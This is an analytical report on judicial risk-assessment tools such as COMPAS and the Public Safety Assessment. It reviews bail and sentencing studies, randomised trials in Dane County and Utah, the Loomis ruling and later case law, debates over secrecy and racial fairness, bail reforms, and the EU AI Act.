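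Albright reports that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail by 50%, which would be a rise from 30 to 45 cases in 100, for example. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can deflect blame by pointing out that release was the official advice. That would also explain why a score alone can have less effect than a score with a recommendation, since a score alone gives the judge no official advice to cite.

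Judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The difference could reflect bias or facts that the score leaves out.

In a large Texas county, Naufal and co-authors compared defendants booked just before and just after the courts adopted a risk score. The two groups should be similar because little else changes in so short a time, though a second reform on the same date would spoil the comparison. Release without money bail increased and detention fell, apparently because the courts released more low-income defendants. Violent rearrests before trial did not increase, but there were some signs of a small increase in non-violent ones.

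### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gave judges a score meant to identify people convicted of nonviolent offences who could safely avoid prison or jail. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of people diverted to alternatives was 34% before statewide adoption and 33% after. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

The overall diversion rate can stay almost the same while judges change whom they divert. Suppose 50 of 100 offenders are low risk. Without scores, judges divert 20 of the low-risk offenders and 14 of the others. With scores, they divert 23 and 10. The overall rate falls only from 34% to 33%, but low-risk offenders are 15% more likely to be diverted.

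Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after courts adopted a risk assessment tool, to measure the effect of the whole policy. They also compared offenders just either side of the low-risk cut-off, to separate the effect of the low-risk label from other changes in the courts. Sentences seem to have become longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

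A later study of over 50,000 convictions, described by Tulane University (2024), also found that the recommendations helped low-risk offenders, who were 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Racial bias in judges' decisions persisted.

Age was a major reason judges departed from the tool's recommendations. Young people reoffend more, so they tend to score higher, but judges often showed them leniency. These judges may still have assessed the risk correctly, since many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that marriage and employment were also associated with more lenient departures, while Black offenders received longer sentences. In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, following every recommendation reduced incarceration but slightly increased reoffending.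 This estimate is rough because the simulation assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

Randomly assigning which cases get a tool is the strongest way to isolate its effect. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School did this with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner, prosecutor and defence lawyer saw the PSA in a random half of first hearings. Because the split was random, later differences between the two halves come from the PSA or from chance.

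The PSA uses age and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also includes a warning flag for violence. Local rules turn these results into a recommendation. In Dane County, the main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) was the first analysis. A later one, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,891 first arrests. Decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 76% of the time when the commissioner had seen it and 70% when the commissioner had not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that judges follow a tool.

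Cash bail became more common in cases where the PSA recommended it (from 43% to 52%) and less common where it did not (from 15% to 11%). These shifts cancelled out, so the overall rate stayed at about 25%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues had to count two kinds of error to find out whether the new decisions were better. One is releasing someone on a signature bond who then gets into trouble, and the other is demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment means the share of people who would behave on a signature bond is the same in both halves, apart from luck. If 60% of one half got a signature bond and behaved, compared with 62% of the other, the second half must have two percentage points less needless cash bail.

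By this method, the PSA did not significantly change the error rate for missed court dates, new crime or violence. Following the PSA in every case would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners imposed. By contrast, an algorithm in New York showed gains in simulation, but it was different and more complex.

The final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports modest changes in bail. For example, among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without. The trial found no significant effect on violence, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

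Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations, though they aren't certain of either. One is that the PSA did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that cash bail had little effect. They estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

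If the second explanation is right, a better score would not have helped much. The PSA raised agreement by about six percentage points. If 5% of the people affected respond to bail, only about three defendants in 1,000 would behave differently. A comparison of 1,891 cases has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points for new crime, so it could not detect an effect that small.

Risk scores may mainly sway judges in close cases, where neither choice is clearly better and changing the decision therefore brings little gain on average. PBS Wisconsin describes a May 2018 hearing for a man with several misdemeanour charges and one earlier missed court date. The commissioner called it a "close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond. The man came to court two months later but broke the terms of his bond that October.

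### The same tool in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from papers alone, without a hearing or lawyers present. The trial randomised which defendants' files included the PSA, so it isolates the PSA's effect in the same way as the Dane County trial.

Their counts allow a direct comparison:

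| | Dane, no PSA | Dane, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends release without cash | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge orders it | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge orders it when the PSA recommends it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |

The PSA's recommendations were about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but Dane County's commissioners were more lenient than Utah's judges. The commissioners were already more lenient than the PSA, so it could do little to increase release there. In Utah, the PSA did increase release, though judges still rejected more than 70% of its recommendations for release without cash bail.

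Within two years, 16% of defendants without the PSA and 17% of those with it had a new arrest or citation, according to a rough calculation from the study's tables. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. A person granted release without cash may still be kept in jail by another case or an immigration hold.

Whether Utah's change was an improvement depends on how much harm cash bail does. Imai and colleagues find that the more harm one attributes to it, the stronger the case for giving judges the PSA. They also criticise risk scores for predicting only what happens if the court does nothing. Two defendants who each have a 40% risk when released without cash bail would get the same score, even if cash bail would prevent a crime by one and make no difference to the other.

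### Are judges right to depart from the advice?

A judge who overrides a risk tool can correct its mistake or add a new one. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who were randomly assigned cases and so had similar defendants on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better.

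According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were significantly less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. These patterns are only suggestive because the sample had just 62 judges, but they show why a rule against all departures could be a mistake: it would also prevent the good ones.

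### What experiments with lay people can add

Online experiments let researchers vary the advice and check every prediction against a known outcome. The advice usually has a modest effect on predictions. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in 7% of cases. Green and Chen found in the same year that advice made people more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm alone. They also found that its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race.

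Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether a warning about bias helps. They asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole to imaginary candidates based on the Broward records. To break the link between race and criminal history, they made Black and white, male and female versions of each record, then added photographs.

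Participants decided some cases alone, some with advice to grant or deny parole, and some with advice plus a chart of the supposed racial bias of the AI system. Both the advice and the charts were simulated. The advice was right exactly half the time, so it contained no useful information. For each participant, the researchers measured the absolute difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates:

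| | Cases per participant | Accuracy | Average racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 60% | 27 points | 27 points |
| Advice | 16 | 59% | 17 points | 19 points |
| Advice and bias chart | 32 | 60% | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the gaps may have shrunk because the number of cases differed between conditions. The last column roughly estimates the average gap for someone who ignores race and is right 60% of the time. With only four Black and four white candidates, such a person will often get one or two more right in one group by luck. With 16 of each, luck affects the gap less. The observed gaps shrink about as much as they would by chance alone. The researchers judged from a simulation run beforehand that the unequal number of cases did not matter, but these figures cast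 doubt on that. A fair test would give every participant the same number of cases in each condition.

Such experiments can show how people respond to a layout, a warning or bad advice, but they are much weaker evidence about judges. A participant risks no public blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime, so the experiments don't test the protection from blame that Albright thinks a recommendation offers. Participants also hear no lawyers and have no duty to weigh punishment or the law. They finish in an hour, so the experiments can't show whether the effect of the scores fades over years, as it did in Kentucky and Virginia.

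### Why the findings differ between places

| Place and decision | Effect on decisions | Effect on new offences |
|---|---|---|
| Broward, sentencing | Less confinement overall, more for high scores | – |
| Kentucky, bail | Slightly more release, which faded | Slight increase |
| Texas county, bail | Less detention | No increase in violence; possibly more non-violent offences |
| Virginia, sentencing | Longer for high scores, shorter for low ones | No robust reduction |
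| Dane County, bail | Cash bail reshuffled; jail days unchanged | None detected |
| Utah, bail | More release without cash | None detected |

The effect of risk scores depends partly on how lenient judges already were. A tool can increase release only where it is more lenient than the judges and they are willing to follow it, as the two PSA trials illustrate. Albright's results suggest that an explicit recommendation for leniency also affects decisions, independently of the score, and a state can change that recommendation without changing the score.

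The studies also measure different things. A comparison of defendants just above and below a cut point can show that a label strongly affects decisions in those cases, even if the policy doesn't change decisions overall. A study of a whole reform may include the effects of other measures in its estimate of the tool's effect. For example, Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, examine the policy changes that came with the PSA in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, not the score in isolation.

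This makes averages across studies hard to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. A 37% cut in the odds would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Dane County trial found no change in jail days or reoffending.

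Racial gaps can change because of the scores themselves or because of how judges depart from the tool's advice. In Broward, Black defendants had higher scores, so judges who relied on the scores widened the gap even while jailing fewer people. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges departed from the advice in ways that were harsher on Black defendants. Following the tool more closely could therefore widen the gap in one court and narrow it in another. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk tools changed racial disparities in either direction, but it found few high-quality studies.

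## Should courts use risk scores, and what does the law allow?

The best-known court ruling on COMPAS came from Wisconsin in July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its analysis. It concerns sentencing, not bail, and lets judges consider a score but restricts how they use it.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped three other charges but had them "read in", which allows the judge to consider them at sentencing.

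The presentence report rated Loomis high risk on all three COMPAS scales: pretrial, general and violent. It also warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk scores, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis received consecutive terms totalling eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

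Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness testified that a judge could not tell from the COMPAS charts whether the software had compared the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without the scores. On appeal, Loomis argued that using the scores had violated his right to due process in three ways.

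A defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis said he could not check a score whose formula was secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis was better placed than Gardner because he had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading. The justices accepted that the report did not explain how the software turned answers into scores.

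Loomis argued that a sentence must fit the individual, whereas COMPAS describes groups. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a constitutional problem, but held that a score considered alongside other facts gives the judge more complete information. The contrast between group and individual evidence is also less sharp than Loomis suggested, since a judge who expects a man to fail on probation because he has failed before is relying on how people with similar records usually behave.

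**Sex.** Loomis objected to any use of sex in the scores. The state replied that COMPAS compares men with men and women with women, and the court concluded that taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate. That doesn't follow from the state's description, because ranking each sex only against itself can hide a real difference in risk, as it may have done in Broward. If men have higher raw scores on average, comparing Loomis only with men would have given him a lower decile than comparing him with everyone. He did not claim that using sex violated equal protection, the more obvious constitutional objection to treating the sexes differently, so the court did not rule on that question.

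### What the ruling allows

The court upheld the sentence and set these rules:

| A judge may consider the score in | A judge may not use the score |
|---|---|
| Diverting low-risk people from prison to an alternative | To decide whether someone goes to prison |
| Assessing whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision | As the determinative factor in that assessment |
| Setting the terms of probation and responses to violations | To decide how severe the sentence is |

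The two columns are hard to separate. Suppose two people with similar records are both heading for prison, and the judge diverts one because he scored 2. The other scored 8 and goes to prison, although a score of 2 would have kept him out. The judge has followed the left-hand column, but the score has still determined who goes to prison.

The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that:

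- the company has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular monitoring and updating;
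- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections staff, not for sentencing.

From these warnings, a judge learns to be careful but not how much weight to give the score. A judge who knows that researchers dispute the racial fairness of COMPAS still doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7, accept it as an 8 or ignore it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS at sentencing by a vote of 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers, yet had refused to accept a brief from its developer, Northpointe. She would have required judges to explain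 the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. On the day of the ruling, Citron wrote in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that Northpointe's method remained a black box. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* argues that the constitutional question should not depend on the court's test of whether a secret score was "determinative". The test is a serious weakness in the ruling, because nobody can check a judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. A judge who was swayed by the score can protect the sentence from appeal by listing other reasons.

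The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017. That refusal set no precedent, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

### Later rulings in Kansas and Iowa

A Kansas court soon gave a defendant more access to his risk assessment than Loomis had received. John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the sentencing guidelines called for probation. His score on the LSI-R, another risk tool, put him in the high-risk group, which allowed the judge to assign him to stricter supervision. His lawyer had asked for the questions, the answers and the points for each item, but received only a cover page with totals.

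In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that this refusal violated due process. State law allowed the stricter supervision only if the score was moderate or higher, so the trial court had to rely on a score that Walls could not check. The appeals court sent the case back for resentencing. Its order did not cover proprietary material, which Walls had not requested, and the opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight in other cases. A Kansas statute gives the parties and the judge, but not the public, access to risk assessments in presentence reports.

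*Walls* and *Loomis* conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because Loomis had the answers on which his score was based and Walls did not. Access to the points for each item also matters more with the LSI-R, the tool used in *Walls*, because its total is a simple sum that a lawyer can recalculate.

Iowa's highest court did not decide the constitutional question in three cases in December 2018 because the defendants had not raised it properly at sentencing, as the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) explains. The Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024) allows a judge to consider a risk assessment in a presentence report if the defendant knew about it and presented no evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in it. That puts the burden on the defendant, who may be unable to meet it if the formula is secret.

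Defendants sometimes want the judge to consider the score. In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), the defendant argued that the trial judge had not realised he was allowed to consider the risk information in the presentence report. The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing.

Some states require judges to consider risk assessments, rather than just allowing it. According to the Wisconsin opinion, by 2016 Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk and needs assessment. In 2010, Indiana's highest court allowed scores to influence how someone serves a sentence, but not its length.

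### What secrecy prevents

None of these courts ordered a company to reveal its formula. What a defendant can contest depends on how much the defence receives:

| Disclosed to the defence | What the defence can then contest |
|---|---|
| Answers | Wrong facts, such as someone else's arrest |
| Weights and formula | Calculation errors, and the effect of a wrong answer on the score |
| Norm group and cutoffs | Whether "high" means high compared with similar people |
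| Validation data | Whether the tool predicts well locally and for people of the defendant's race and sex |

Suppose a form records 12 arrests when the true number is 7, and each arrest adds 0.05 to the raw score. Correcting the error would lower the score by 0.25 points. In Northpointe's composite norm group, that would move a raw score of 0.3 (high) to 0.05 (medium). A lawyer who has the form's answers but not the weights can prove the mistake, but can't prove that it changed the risk label. Glenn Rodríguez had this problem after his parole board denied him parole.

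Northpointe has a commercial interest in keeping the COMPAS formula secret, since a competitor could copy a published one. But a court can protect that interest by letting a defence expert examine the formula under an order not to share it. Accuracy doesn't seem to require secrecy either. The Public Safety Assessment's developers publish its weights, and in Broward County a model with two variables predicted as well as COMPAS.

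Legislatures can settle more directly than courts whether defendants may see how a risk tool works. A 2019 Idaho law opens the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and bars developers from citing trade secrecy to refuse a defendant's request for them. Illinois requires courts that use a pretrial tool to give the defence its scoring system, and lets defendants challenge the tool's validity.

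Openness alone doesn't make a score fair, since a court could still adopt a rule whose faults anyone can see.

### The case for using scores

Supporters of risk scores point out that judges already make predictions without them. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin justices worried about decisions based on intuition or habit, and repeated an earlier warning about conclusions that merely seem correct at the moment. Jung and colleagues also found that unaided judges disagree widely about whom to release.

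A score could also keep people out of jail. In the New York bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, a simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% with no increase in crime. The American Bar Association, which the Wisconsin justices cite, says that locking up low-risk people with higher-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, argues more broadly that technology can make policing, prosecution and jails fairer and more effective.

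The New York figure estimates what would happen if courts followed the algorithm, and real judges often don't. The field studies found mostly modest or temporary changes. The argument for risk scores is still strong where the alternative is money bail, which sorts people by wealth, so that a dangerous defendant with $10,000 can leave jail while a harmless one without it stays. Using a moderately accurate score instead would at least base the decision on something relevant.

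It is weaker where the alternative is to release nearly everyone. A score can then add little except reasons to detain.

### Mayson: prediction repeats the past

The legal scholar Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, agrees that scores reproduce racial inequality but thinks most proposed remedies don't address the cause. Any prediction assumes the future will resemble the past. If 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants were rearrested in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will show the same gap, whether it comes from software or a judge.

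She rejects three common remedies:

- **Removing inputs that correlate with race.** If arrests really were more common in one group, this can close the gap only by making the prediction less accurate.
- **Adjusting the outputs until the groups match.** Without knowing how often people in each group actually offend, nobody can tell whether the adjustment corrects an error or creates one.
- **Returning to judges' own predictions.** Mayson compares an algorithm to a precise mirror of the past and a judge to a cloudy one. Discarding the algorithm makes the inequality harder to see but does not remove it.

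Her own proposal depends on why the data differ. If arrest records do not fairly represent serious crime, courts have no basis for predicting serious crime from them, and should not predict "any arrest" merely because it is easier to measure. COMPAS's general recidivism scale is open to this criticism because it counts misdemeanours as well as felonies. If the data are fair, courts could use the same algorithm to direct help, and should respond to a high risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. For example, a court could offer someone who is likely to miss a hearing a text reminder and a lift instead of jailing them.

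A false positive does less harm when a court uses a risk score to offer support than when it uses the score to jail someone. An unnecessary reminder does almost no harm, but a person who spends an unnecessary month in jail may lose a job or a home. Support can still become a form of control if a court orders treatment or frequent meetings and then punishes people for missing them.

Mayson's comparison of judges with algorithms is less secure. She expects judges' predictions to be as racially unequal as the algorithms', but this needs to be tested and may be true in some courts and not others. Her argument still applies to any proposal to abolish the tools and leave prediction to judges.

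### The case for removing them from bail

In July 2018, more than 100 civil-rights and community organisations, brought together by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, published a statement opposing pretrial risk assessment tools. They wanted courts to end money bail and release most defendants without scoring them.

They also set out principles for places that kept using the tools. A tool should never recommend detention, and at most should recommend a hearing where the defence can contest the evidence. It should also report a defendant's chance of success. In the invented example of a tool that predicts violence, 20% of the people it flagged were rearrested for a violent crime. A judge would probably react differently to "an 80% chance of no violent arrest" than to "high risk", though both describe the same people.

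The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had long promoted risk assessment tools, reversed its position in February 2020. It concluded that the tools deepen racial inequality because they rely on data shaped by structural racism.

This reason is not enough if judges then make the same predictions from the same criminal records. The abolitionists' better argument is for removing the need for most predictions. If a law requires release for everyone charged with minor offences, neither a judge nor an algorithm has to make a prediction in those cases. The Dane County trial offers some support, since its researchers suspected that cash bail had little effect on behaviour.

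For people accused of serious violence, courts still have a choice between a score, a judge's assessment and a fixed rule based on the charge. A fixed rule is easy to understand and contest, but it gives more power to prosecutors, who choose the charge, and treats everyone facing that charge alike.

### Bail reform in three states

New Jersey almost eliminated money bail in January 2017. Judges there receive a Public Safety Assessment score and can order detention only after a hearing. The state's courts reported that the pretrial jail population fell by 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Part of that fall came before the law took effect, so the score can't explain all of it. Far fewer Black people were in jail by 2018, but they still made up 54% of the jail population, the same share as in 2012.

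California's legislature voted in 2018 to replace money bail with risk assessment. The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25, and voters rejected the law in November 2020 by 56% to 44%, which kept money bail in place. Some civil-rights groups also opposed the law because they wanted to end money bail without replacing it with algorithms. In 2021, the California Supreme Court ruled in *In re Humphrey* that judges may not detain people solely because they can't afford bail.

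Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023, after its Supreme Court upheld the law. Release is now the default, and prosecutors who want to detain someone must request a hearing and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee. Courts may use a validated risk tool, but not as the only reason for detention. Illinois ended money bail without replacing it with a score, though judges must still predict danger in the cases that reach a hearing.

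Federal policy later turned against such reforms. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to list places that had largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and told agencies to identify federal funds to those places that could be cut. That November, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment requiring judges to deny bail for some violent and sexual crimes if prosecutors meet a set standard of proof. North Carolina also restricted release without money bail for people charged with violence. These measures depend more on the charge than on a risk score.

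### PATTERN in federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to create a risk assessment system for federal prisons. The system, called PATTERN, does not affect bail or the original sentence. Prisoners earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes, and those whom PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can generally use the credits to leave prison earlier. Others usually need special approval to do so.

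PATTERN avoids some of the problems in *Loomis*. The Justice Department published the tool's scoring, and prisoners can lower their scores by completing programmes. But reviews for the National Institute of Justice found that PATTERN overpredicted general recidivism among Black prisoners compared with white prisoners. A high score can keep someone in prison for more months, although it doesn't lengthen the sentence itself.

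### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

The Act classifies systems that assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis as "high-risk" and allows them, subject to rules on data quality, record keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the rules for this category will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

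A tool such as COMPAS would probably count as high-risk under the Act if staff and judges considered its score together with the facts of a proven offence. Simple scoring tables are harder to classify, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, but many tables use weights that a statistical model learned from data. A high score has the same consequences for a prisoner whether people or a model set the weights.

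### Prison scores and official guidance in 2026

The same question arose in Michigan in November 2026. Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state would start testing a new prisoner classification system in selected men's prisons on 1 December. The classification affects how freely prisoners can move and which activities and programmes they can join. The nonprofit Recidiviz helped develop the system. It says the system follows rules and does not use AI to classify anyone, according to *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026).

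Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% better, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated that. If the figure means that 26 of every 100 flagged prisoners would become violent instead of 20, most flags would still be wrong.

RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) criticises the habit of governing very different tools as if they were one technology. RAND wrote it for a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan policy organisation. The task force's own guidance, *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, takes an agency through five phases, from checking whether it is ready to use AI to reassessing a tool already in use. The guidance also includes a protocol for prohibited systems.

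In September 2026 the task force applied this guidance to three hypothetical cases: software that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI tools for public defenders, and AI tools that classify prisoners (Roberts, 2026, *Critical Case Studies*). The prison case is the closest to COMPAS, but none of the three concerns a bail or sentencing score. The guidance would give a court a procedure for deciding whether to keep COMPAS, but the task force does not endorse or reject any product.

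That procedure also requires expertise. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice*, which builds on the task force's work, warns that most agencies won't be able to assemble teams to evaluate these systems, and that most of the practitioners vendors sell to lack the time and expertise to evaluate them independently.
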